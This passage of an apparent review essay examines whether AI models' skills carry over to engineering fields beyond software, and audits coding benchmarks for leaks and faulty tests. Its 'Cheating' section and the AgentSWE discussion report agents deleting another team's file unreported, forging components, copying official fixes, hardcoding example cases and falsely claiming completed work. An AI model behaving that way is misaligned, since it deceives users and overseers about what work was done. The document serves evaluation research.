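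| Robotics (10) | 27% | 50% | 17% | 27% |
| Mechanical systems (7) | 0% | 14% | 0% | 5% |
| Signal processing (18) | 18% | 25% | 13% | 21% |
| Structural design (13) | 26% | 23% | 39% | 42% |
| Analog circuits (5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's gains were largest in operating systems and digital hardware, the two fields closest to programming. Five of the eight operating-system tasks ask for working code, and engineers describe digital hardware in languages that resemble code. In structural design, o1 did no better than GPT-4o. McLaughlin's view predicts this pattern, but the evidence is limited. Each field has so few tasks that one or two lucky passes can change a score a lot, and DeepSeek's pair of models shows the pattern only for digital hardware.

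Reasoning models were also more consistent. Guo and colleagues ran every task three times and divided the number of tasks a model passed all three times by the number it passed at least once. The ratio was 0.62 for o1 and 0.61 for o3, against 0.35 for V3 and 0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These figures imply that o3 solved roughly 40 to 46% of the tasks at least once, but only 24 to 28% all three times. RLVR should improve consistency, because it reinforces solutions that a model already finds some of the time. An engineer would still have to check every design, because a single answer doesn't show whether the model solves that task reliably.

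No model passed any of the five analog-circuit tasks. Strict formatting rules account for some of the failures. On one task, a circuit file automatically scores zero if it has a dot before certain keywords. On a similar task, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote in its reasoning that there must be no dot, then produced a file with one. That circuit would not have worked anyway. The task called for an amplifier of about twenty transistors, but the model used eight and did not connect the amplifier's inputs to its output. On partial credit, GPT-4o averaged 26 points out of 100 in this field and o3 averaged 20, so there is no sign that reasoning training helped.

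### Is the knowledge missing?

Guo and colleagues labelled the causes of three models' failures. Gaps in domain knowledge and violations of stated constraints together made up 55 to 67% of the labels, and arithmetic errors at most 9%. Some of the labels are doubtful. In one published example, o4-mini derives a controller and then divides the top and bottom of the resulting fraction by 3.3166, which leaves its value unchanged. Guo and colleagues call this a domain-knowledge error because they say it changes the strength of the controller, but the model's answer to that step agrees with the formula in the task.

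A better way to find the cause is to change the question and see how the score changes. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with problems at three levels of difficulty. Level 1 problems need one formula, such as the energy a drone uses in 30 minutes at 200 watts. Level 2 problems need several steps. For example, a drone flies 3 km uphill and then 3 km on the flat, all at 30 km/h. It draws 180 watts on the flat and 20% more uphill, and the question is whether an 8,000 mAh battery at 11.1 volts is enough. (It is, because each half takes six minutes, so the trip needs 21.6 + 18 = 39.6 watt-hours, and the battery holds 88.8.) Level 3 has 43 open-ended problems from modelling competitions, comparable to designing a whole drone delivery service.

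For Levels 1 and 2, Zhou and colleagues wrote three further versions of each problem:

- *Perturbed.* The numbers and wording change, but the structure stays the same. If the score falls, the model was probably relying on having met the original or something very like it.
- *Knowledge-enhanced.* This is the perturbed version with the relevant formulas, constants and definitions added. For the drone, it might state that energy is power times time. A rise over the perturbed score means that the model lacked the knowledge or did not recognise that it applied.
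- *Mathematical.* Only the calculation remains, with no drone and no battery. A further rise measures the model's trouble in turning a described situation into equations. Any errors left over lie in the mathematics or in the answer key.

On Level 2, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B lost 11.4 percentage points when the problems were perturbed. It gained 16.6 points when given the relevant knowledge and another 15.5 when only the mathematics remained. It was therefore sensitive to changes in the problems, lacked some of the knowledge they required, and had trouble turning them into mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved more than 80% of Level 2, had corresponding changes of only −1.2, +2.4 and +0.1 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is structuring the problem before any calculation. That is true of the smaller models, but by September 2025 neither structuring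 textbook problems nor knowing the formulas was much of an obstacle for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Level 3 was harder for every model. The best scored about 7, compared with an average of 8.58 for the human entries, although those came from competition winners and top students. Models were good at picking out the relevant information but weak at domain-specific reasoning and at allowing for uncertainty. The conference version, *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026), still reports that models score well below people on these problems. Most of the 16 models in the 2025 test were ordinary chat models, so it provides little evidence about reasoning training. It does show that a strong model can have the textbook knowledge and still do worse than good human entrants at open-ended work.

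### Correct answers and unfamiliar working

A model can reach a correct answer by a faulty method, which may then fail on the next engineering job. *EngChain* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores the intermediate steps as well as the answers. It has 90 templates for textbook problems in chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering, each filled with 15 sets of random but physically realistic numbers so that a model could not just recall the answers. In the November 2025 results, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini had the most correct final answers, at 63.1%, while the best score for intermediate steps was 19.3%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gull and colleagues interpret this gap as models reaching correct answers through faulty reasoning.

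Gull and colleagues' own follow-up undermines that description. A step earned credit only if its wording resembled a step in the reference solution and its number was within 2%. They asked GPT-4o to examine the 4,118 steps that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed, and it judged 74% of them valid alternatives. The step score therefore mostly measures whether a model uses the same method as the reference solution. Of the 1,072 steps that GPT-4o considered real errors, 59% were conceptual, such as applying the wrong principle or formula, and 14% were calculation slips. No human checked these verdicts, so the proportions are rough, but they agree with Guo and colleagues' finding that arithmetic is a minor problem.

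Reasoning models had no clear advantage on final answers. DeepSeek-R1 got 59.9% right, and V3.2, a later DeepSeek model, got 61.3%. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by less than three points. This is weak evidence against transfer, because eleven models of very different strength all scored between 52 and 63%, and GPT-4.1 mini did better than the full GPT-4.1. Something other than engineering ability probably kept the scores so close. The limit of 4,096 tokens per answer may have cut reasoning models off before they finished. Some of the 90 templates may also have been faulty, since a language model approved 85 of them without further human review.

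Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 69% of the intermediate problems and 45% of the advanced ones, which require a long series of calculations, each using the result of the one before. The advanced problems also use harder mathematics, so length alone does not explain the lower score.

### Designing with a simulator

Some failures on EngDesign occur because the tasks require results that nobody could produce without software. One task requires the stiffest structure that fills only a quarter of a given rectangle, computed over about 8,000 small elements. The model o4-mini used the textbook formula for a solid beam and guessed how stiffness would change with less material. Another task requires the length of a vehicle's path around obstacles. The same model ignored the obstacles, gave roughly the straight-line distance, and estimated its error at five centimetres. These failures show that the model will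 invent results, but they are weak evidence of how well it would have designed with proper tools.

Guo and colleagues also let o3 revise its designs on a subset of 71 tasks, giving it the grading program's measurements and logs after each attempt. Its pass rate rose to almost 60% after ten rounds. Part of that gain comes from having ten attempts. The feedback was also unusually good, since it came from the same program that decided whether the design passed. No analog circuit design passed, even after ten rounds.

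*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer AI models in October 2026 under conditions closer to an engineer's. Its 101 tasks, in ten fields, each require a working model in Simulink, a program in which engineers connect blocks into a diagram and simulate the system it describes. The agents could build, run and revise a Simulink model any number of times. They had no web access or example models, and they could not see the tests used to grade their work.

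The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding harness, scored 42.86 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its own harness scored 41.72, which is not a significant difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 28.40, and the weakest of the six systems scored 1.60. Reference models that the researchers had built or adapted averaged 96. Both leading models came out in spring 2026, and the test did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The top score of 43 in 2026 cannot be compared with o3's 34% in 2025 to measure progress, because the tasks, tools and scoring are all different.

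Opus 4.8's overall score of 42.86 measures the quality of the engineering models it built, not the percentage of tasks it completed. To score at all, a model must run and contain the required parts and connections. It then receives up to six marks, which are combined using a weighted geometric mean. For an electric axle with regenerative braking, Opus 4.8 got full or nearly full marks for accuracy, output quality, response time and robustness, 78 for physical mechanism and 72 for control, which gave a score of 88. A zero on any one mark makes the whole score zero, which is severe but reasonable for a machine that has to work as a whole. With an ordinary average, Opus 4.8's overall score would have been 50. Two engineers who rated 30 of the models without seeing the scores ranked them almost the same way as the automatic grader, with a rank correlation of 0.94, so the low scores are unlikely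 to be caused by faulty grading.

Opus 4.8 did much worse without access to simulation. Zhang and colleagues took ten tasks on which it had scored highly and let it keep its tools for building models but not for running them. Its score fell from 78.46 to 7.88, and it delivered a model in only 53% of runs. Choosing tasks with high scores exaggerates the fall somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain a drop of 70 points. The agent had been succeeding by trying things, measuring the results and making repairs. Reinforcement learning on software might be expected to instil this habit, and it also worked on motors and aircraft when the agent could run simulations.

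### A harness that divides the work

Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026) went further in *MarkovSim*, also published in October, and built a harness specifically for finite-element analysis. This method predicts how an object will bend, heat up or vibrate by dividing it into many small pieces and solving the equations for all of them together. Even a simple job takes dozens of operations in the software, each depending on the simulation model produced by the earlier ones.

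The harness makes the language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, settle the specification, write a plan, and then carry it out one step at a time. Each step has an objective and a way to verify it. The model works on a temporary copy and adds the result to the real one only after checking that the commands ran and that the physics is as intended, sometimes by looking at a rendered picture. The harness then clears the model's context so that old attempts do not pile up, and starts the next step with a short summary and access to the stored records. In one run, for a thin hemispherical shell under load, the model took four attempts to mark out the points and edges needed for the analysis.

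Lei and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 on six standard problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the published answer. Two of the problems came from FEABench, an earlier test of language-model agents on finite-element analysis. The result is impressive for a model that was about a year old, but it was only partly due to the model. The harness supplied notes on the physics and on how to use the software. A second agent, running on the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, acted as a supervising engineer, approving plans and correcting mistakes without access to the answers. Lei and colleagues did not report Sonnet 4.5's results on the same problems without the harness. The problems are also well known, and some of their answers have been in print since 1986.

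The two October results are compatible. SimuVerity's agents had to divide up an unfamiliar system themselves and guess what a hidden test would check, while MarkovSim's model followed a procedure set in advance, with a check after every step, on problems whose answer was a single number.

### Parts that do not work together

Of the 57 points that Opus 4.8 missed in SimuVerity, about 23 come from runs that never produced a qualifying model. The other 34 come from models that ran and had the right parts but behaved wrongly. One was a robot arm whose chain of joints from base to gripper was much like the reference design, but it scored zero on every mark because of faults in how the parts were arranged, driven and connected. A radar model also resembled its reference but could not estimate a target's distance or speed properly. In both cases the agent could evidently identify what such a system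 should contain.

In battery systems, 87% of Opus 4.8's runs qualified, but the qualifying models averaged only 38 points. In power electronics, 44% qualified, and the qualifying models averaged 58. A general weakness in long tasks would not produce such different results between fields, so some of the trouble must be specific to the field, whether a lack of knowledge or of practice with its typical designs.

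Missing textbook knowledge is probably not the main cause of failure for strong models, except perhaps in analog circuits. Lack of tools explains much of the poor performance in 2025, but not the 57 points that Opus 4.8 missed when it had a simulator. The remaining difficulty is mostly in making correct parts work together. Knowledge may still matter there, since knowing a formula for a battery is different from knowing how a battery model goes wrong when a motor draws current from it. Repeating SimuVerity with the relevant physics written into each task, as Zhou and colleagues did for textbook problems, would help to separate missing knowledge from difficulty in combining parts. Experiments with artificial tasks can go further by controlling exactly which skills a model has learned.

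The evidence supports a limited version of Lambert's prediction. The habit of testing and revising carries over to fields with little dedicated training, provided that the model can run something and see the result, but skill at producing the initial design carries over much less. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software, but a later version in the same series still could not reliably build a battery model that behaved realistically.

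## Audits of the benchmarks: leaked answers, faulty tests and cheating

All the scores so far rest on the assumptions that the models had not seen the answers during training and that passing the hidden tests means doing the task. In 2026, several companies and research groups checked these assumptions for the best-known software benchmarks and found both unreliable. Some of the resulting errors raise scores, while others lower them.

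### Correct fixes that fail

OpenAI had screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified to make sure they were sound. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only six points, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

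The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. One of these problems concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure and was ignoring the type hints in Python code. The maintainers' fix added a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name but the issue never mentions. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails with an import error.

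In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the issue didn't ask for. For example, the mathematics library SymPy has a function that finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. With a = 17², n = 5 and p = 17, the function did not return zero, even though 0⁵ and 17² are both divisible by 17. The maintainers fixed this fault and two others in a single change, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the fault that the issue described but failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the audited problems had other faults.

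The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. The full number is probably higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably. Since o3 passed the tests for those problems, they can't be impossibly strict, but some could be too lenient.

### Fixes recalled from training

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, and its tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added edit_only in about version 4.1 or 4.2. It noted that the code it was given might predate the change, decided to add the parameter, and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

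The model remembered Django's release notes, which gave it the one detail that it couldn't have deduced from the issue. It still had to write working code, so this wasn't simple copying. We know about the release notes only because the model happened to write down what it remembered. Anyone who saw only the finished code would have thought that the model had worked out what Django's users needed and designed a sensible way to provide it.

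Narrow tests make such memories more useful. A model would have to guess the name get_annotation unless it remembered the pyreverse fix. Once models can solve all the sound problems, the remaining points therefore go mostly to those that remember the most fixes. The 31 suspicious solutions are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months, so memory could account for all of that progress. It is much less likely to explain the whole rise of 48 points since GPT-4o, although it may also have helped, unnoticed, with ordinary problems.

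OpenAI also checked whether models from other companies remembered the fixes. It gave GPT-5 the description, original fix and tests for each problem, and up to 15 turns to draw the same information out of GPT-5.2's chat version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model rated the replies, and in the strongest cases a second check confirmed that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some problems or fixes:

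- GPT-5.2 got a one-line hint about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. It produced the exact fix, including a check for a missing password, which the hint did not mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method of a change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted word for word a comment that the fix had removed.
- Gemini 3 Flash got only a problem's identification number, and gave details of the description and the corrected pattern for valid usernames.

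OpenAI's published examples show that all three companies' training data included some of the benchmark's answers, but OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised. It also chose models that don't reason at length, so the results may differ for reasoning models. And a model that can reproduce a fix under persistent questioning won't necessarily do so while working on the code.

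### How large the errors are

Leaked answers and lenient tests raise scores, and tests that are too narrow or too wide lower them. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for repairing faults in running systems, cites a finding that 7.8% of SWE-bench patches count as correct although they fail the developers' own test suite. These errors may not cancel out, because they affect models differently. A model that has memorised more of its training data gains more from leaks and loses less to narrow tests.

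*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) finds that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the error in the benchmark's tests. The exact size of that error is uncertain, because the estimate treats tests from another project, SWE-ABS, as correct and relies on simulation for how often good solutions fail. Even so, a lead of one or two points on this benchmark is no reason to prefer one agent to another.

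The software that runs the tests can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a grader that did not run, a cost counted twice, and a record of an action that the agent never took. All three errors produced results that looked normal. The cases come from only two leaderboards, so we can't tell from them how common such errors are.

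### SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. The tasks often require changes to several files. OpenAI had found fewer leaks in this benchmark with its memory probe, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

OpenAI withdrew the advice in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its report, says the best score had by then risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an outsider's audit of all the tasks, estimates that 15 to 24%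 are unsolvable.

Some of the broken tasks are easier to pass because their tests are lenient. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. In another 24.7%, the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. If no honest solution could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be 75.3%, or 76.7% using the agents' figures. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some tasks whose instructions did not properly specify what the tests required. It may have guessed correctly, perhaps by following the project's conventions, or it may have remembered the answer or looked it up.

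Some models looked up the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying fixes from the projects' histories. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run in which the agent could read both the official fix and the hidden tests from its workspace. It was meant to diagnose a connection fault, but it submitted the official fix. The US standards agency NIST calls this "solution contamination" and warns that its counts of such cases may be too low because its transcript search tool can miss some.

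Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, measured how much copying had helped one leading model, which had copied official fixes from the web on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site it had copied from, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or about two-thirds. The other 114 successes, worth almost 16 points on the full benchmark, depended on copying. A transcript that shows an agent copying an answer therefore doesn't establish whether the agent could have found it independently.

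Dan and colleagues also repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89, after 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks that audits had flagged. The total of 480 is much higher than OpenAI's count, partly because it includes small adjustments to how the tests run.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | 247 | Lowers them |
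| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 141 | Lowers them |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 34 | Mostly raises them |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 22 | Raises them |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers them |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

One faulty task involved listing the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test required "Sample", while agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app". None of the setups the team had run on the original version solved it. After the engineers added a sentence about removing the ".app" ending, all five systems that tried it succeeded.

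With web access blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Blocking the web should have lowered scores, so the repairs evidently raised them by more. The repairs might have made the tasks too easy. For each task corrected after an audit, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its fix had to solve it using only the new instructions. This shows that the instructions were sufficient, but they might still have given too much away. The tasks and their fixes were also public before the models came out, and as Dan and colleagues acknowledge, blocking the web doesn't stop a model from remembering them. The score therefore shows that most of the remaining failures on the old benchmark were caused by faults in the benchmark itself, but not that Opus 5 could do equally well on changes that nobody has published.

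### Newly written tasks

Testing that requires new tasks. In November, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) published *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a set of 100 tasks written by 17 engineers from the freelance marketplace Toptal. The tasks cover 87 open-source projects and 11 programming languages. For each task, an engineer wrote a request for a change to a project, solved it, and kept the solution unpublished. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical solution changes 471 lines, compared with an average of 33 in the original SWE-bench. The researchers searched 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates of their tasks.

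A change earns partial credit for each requirement it meets, and a typical task has ten. If the ten have equal weight, a change that meets nine scores 0.9. If the author marked the missing requirement as essential, the score drops to a set limit, such as 0.6. Fourteen of the tasks also have conditions that reduce the score to zero, such as the model editing the project's own tests.

Seven models attempted each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three weakest models scored between 32 and 34%. These averages include partial credit, and only 26.6% of Opus 5.5's runs were fully correct. The special penalties lowered its score by just 3.7 points. Most of its lost credit came from requirements it hadn't met.

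These are low scores for models that get nearly full marks on older benchmarks, but the researchers chose tasks that current models find difficult. The engineers who wrote the tasks had to run each one five times against a leading model, usually Claude Opus 5. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model would succeed with ordinary requests. In one respect they are slightly too high, because the researchers repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output instead of counting them as failures. They did this for 27 runs by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

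Opus 5.5 produced a fully correct change at least once on 47 of the 100 tasks. It couldn't have remembered those solutions because nobody had published them, and it had no internet access during the test. It could still have known the surrounding code. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that the projects are public and probably in the models' training data, so the benchmark tests "problem solving in familiar-looking code".

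Private code avoids that problem. In September, the company Specific Labs released a small test that uses code licensed from real businesses (*Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). One task is to repair a billing system that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, others need the rate for the buyer's address, and some customers are exempt. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted ten tasks eight times. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's harness, succeeded in 38.8% of runs.

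This is weak evidence. With only ten tasks, one unusually easy or hard task can move a score by up to ten points. Specific Labs also describes its instructions as slightly underspecified, and OpenAI's audits showed how often missing instructions cause correct solutions to fail. Readers can't check whether that happened here, because the code is private.

Three models took all three of these tests:

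| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2: tasks solved | ExpertCrowd-SWE: average credit | ExpertCrowd-SWE: fully correct runs | Real-SWE: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 46.5% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 63.7% | 23.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 40.0% | 3.8% | 31.2% |

The drop from the first column could come from memory, but also from other differences between the tests. SWE-Bench Pro V2 gives the model a detailed specification, whereas the other two tests give it a short request and leave it to find the project's conventions. ExpertCrowd-SWE leaves out tasks that are easy for models. The harnesses and effort settings also differ. Comparing old and new tasks of equal difficulty, with equally detailed instructions, would show how much memory contributes. EngiBench made a similar comparison for textbook engineering by rewriting problems, but nobody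 has done this for these models on large software projects.

### Cheating

A model can also pass a task it was not trained on without doing what the user wanted. In December, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

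Gray Swan's definition includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing boundaries. In one scenario, the agent must free up space in file storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A test that checked only the free space would have passed this run.

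We can't conclude that 62.8% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's successes on other benchmarks are false, because Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private and opportunities to cheat vary from one test to another. Dan and colleagues blocked the most obvious opportunities in SWE-Bench Pro V2, and Gemini 3.8 Flash still solved 94.9% of the tasks. When it couldn't download a component it needed, it sometimes forged one, and in three tasks the forgery passed the tests in the agent's own workspace. These forgeries failed when Dan and colleagues applied only the submitted changes to a clean copy of the project and tested it.

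Reinforcement learning can strengthen cheating as well as useful habits. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models and has the lowest rate of cheating, so training a model to do long tasks does not have to make it cheat often. Its developers have evidently found ways to discourage cheating, at least in situations like Gray Swan's.

### Passing the examples and failing the task

An agent can pass a test without doing the task, even if it follows all the rules. In *AgentSWE* (October 2026), Wang, Qian and colleagues gave AI models written requirements for new AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The model building each agent could test it repeatedly on two example cases and received scores and feedback. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six new cases, which covered parts of the requirements that the examples had left out.

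Five models each built ten agents from scratch. The 50 agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the new cases, and 20 scored zero. Eleven finished development with scores of at least 90 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the new cases. One of these eleven had the two example cases written into its code.

The new cases were broader than the examples, which accounts for some of the drop. But the requirements stated what the new cases would test, so the models had the information they needed. Wang and colleagues also found a large drop when the examples and the new cases came from the same pool. In that test, they asked models to improve five existing agents. The average improvement was 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 on the new cases. The most extreme result came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had its agent recognise types of task by keyword and follow a prepared plan for each. The agent gained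 59.4 points on the examples and lost 15.1 on the new cases.

Many of the agents built from scratch didn't run properly. Of the 270 runs on new cases that the researchers traced, 58% failed basic checks, usually because the agent crashed or ran out of time. A reader could not have predicted this from the code. A language model that reviewed the code without running it gave an average quality score of 44.2 to agents that scored zero on the new cases and 45.8 to the others. (This leaves out the weakest model, Qwen3.6, which did badly on both measures.) The builders' own reports were more reliable but still needed checking, since six of 42 claimed that work was complete when the records showed otherwise.

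Wang and colleagues tested whether more examples would help by varying the number on two of the tasks. Going from no examples to two raised the average score by 34.3 points on one task and 29.3 on the other. Going from two to four made no difference on the first task and lowered the score on the second from 33.5 to 15.2, although each average comes from only three runs. Giving the finished agents two and a half times as long per case did not close the gap between the examples and the new cases, where the averages were 70.3 and 31.5 respectively.

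The exact scores are less reliable than the gap between examples and new cases. Results varied greatly between repeated runs, with GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, scoring 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts at the same task. A language model did the grading, and the study did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. But the gap appeared across several models and kinds of task, and it qualifies the finding that the habit of testing and revising carries over to other engineering fields. In AgentSWE, the models also tested and revised their work, but mostly just until the examples worked. The habit's usefulness depends on the quality of the tests, and these models did not reliably write better ones from the requirements.

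### Which kind of "unseen" can outsiders verify?

Outsiders can verify only the weakest of the five ways a task can be new, which is that it is a new instance. They can write a task, keep its solution private and cut off the model's access to the web, as Vrdoljak and colleagues did. Testing whether a model has memorised a published benchmark is less conclusive. If the model recites the original fix, its training data must have contained it, but if it doesn't, the questions may have failed to prompt the recall.

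A new repository is harder to verify. The code has to be private, so readers must trust its owner, as with Specific Labs. Even the owner may not know whether an employee has published parts of it or whether it closely resembles public code.

Whether a task's field, length or success criterion is new to a model depends on what the model practised during training, which the leading labs don't publish. METR can establish that a task takes a person 20 hours, but not whether a lab has trained its model on other 20-hour tasks. Toptal's engineers can invent their own grading rules, but a lab may already have rewarded its model for following similar ones. So when Claude Opus 5.5 makes a correct change that nobody has published, it can't have remembered the solution, but Anthropic may have trained it on thousands of requests of the same kind.

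## Training experiments: does practice on one kind of task help with another?

University groups and a few companies have run the controlled experiments that commercial releases can't provide, mostly on models that anyone can download. In most of these experiments, practice on one kind of task helped with others. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from skill and how much from something simpler, such as learning to put the answer in the place the grader checks.

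### How the comparison works

Researchers test a model on one kind of task, train it only on another kind, and then repeat the test. The model's size and pretraining are the same in both tests, so neither can explain a change in the score. Suppose a model's score on contest programming rises from 30% to 41% after training only on mathematics. In that case, something it gained from the mathematics training was useful for programming.

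A model may improve on B for an uninteresting reason. A base model often produces the right answer but buries it in rambling text, and practice on almost any set of questions fixes this. Many researchers therefore train a second copy of the model by supervised fine-tuning on the same problems. If only the copy trained with reinforcement learning improves on B, exposure to the problems can't be the whole explanation.

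Pretraining has nearly always covered the second kind of task, so a model that improves on it after practising the first is usually making better use of what it already knew. The experiment can't show how the model learned it.

### New rules for the same game

In the simplest experiments, the second task is the first with one rule changed. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gave an 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama four playing cards and asked for a calculation that uses each card once and equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the instructions included these new values. For example, with a 2, a 4, a 6 and a king, 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 works under the training rule and 13 × 2 − 6 + 4 works under the test rule.

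The other task was to follow written directions through city streets. The model practised answering with compass points and then had to answer with "left" and "right". Two further tests kept the rules but changed the pictures, from black card suits to red ones and from New York to other cities. Both copies of the model began with the same supervised fine-tuning. One copy then continued with supervised fine-tuning while the other switched to reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation.

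| Test | Shared starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Directions as text, new vocabulary (correct steps) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Cards as pictures, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Directions with pictures, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is too steep to be a loss of navigation skill. A model that keeps answering "northeast" when the instructions permit only "left" and "right" will get almost every step wrong, however well it understands the route. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reproduced the setup and found that models followed the instructions well early in supervised fine-tuning but soon stopped doing so. It suggests that the model learned to react to surface patterns because every training example used the same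 fixed instructions. More varied examples might have prevented much of the drop.

Reinforcement learning had limits too. Without the initial fine-tuning, every run on the card game failed because the model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards. Reinforcement learning also could not repair a model that had been fine-tuned too much. The gain depended on feedback as well. When the model could revise its answer up to ten times using feedback from the checker, its score on the new card values rose by 6 points. With a single attempt and the same total computation, it rose by half a point. Much of what carried over was probably the ability to use corrections, which a model also needs when a test fails during engineering work.

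### Better answers or better formatting?

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) tested whether training helps with much less similar tasks. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only on fixing bugs, then tested it in five other areas, including mathematics and general knowledge. A repair in the wrong format earned a reward of −1, and any other repair earned between 0 and 1 depending on how closely its text matched the developers' own fix. Calculating the reward did not require running any code.

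After training on software tasks, the model's mathematics score rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, but about three-quarters of the gain came from formatting. The grader accepted only answers written in one particular form. When Wei and colleagues also accepted another common form, the original model scored 70.9% and the trained model still scored 73.7%.

Training on bug fixes raised the original model's accuracy in predicting a program's output from 61.9% to 75.5%. The fine-tuned copy reached 75.1%, so reinforcement learning was not essential for this improvement. Two scores for writing code that uses existing libraries stayed at 28.4% and 29.1%. Of the five areas, this is the closest to everyday software work, and it depends heavily on knowing what each library's functions do. Training on bug fixes evidently added none of that knowledge, or none that the test could detect.

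Wei and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on average, but this result also depends on formatting. Averaged over the five areas, the fine-tuned copy lost 1.3 points when the mathematics was graded strictly and gained 0.7 when it was graded leniently. Its training material also included general coding and conversation examples, so the two copies had not practised on quite the same things.

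### From mathematics to programming and conversation

The reverse experiment, which tests whether training on mathematics helps in other fields, is closer to what Lambert and McLaughlin disagreed about. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and the others to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, either with or without its long reasoning.

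Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in a single number, the Transferability Index. They first compute the average relative gain on a group of tests g:

ΔR_g = average of (score after − score before) / score before

They then divide by the gain in mathematics:

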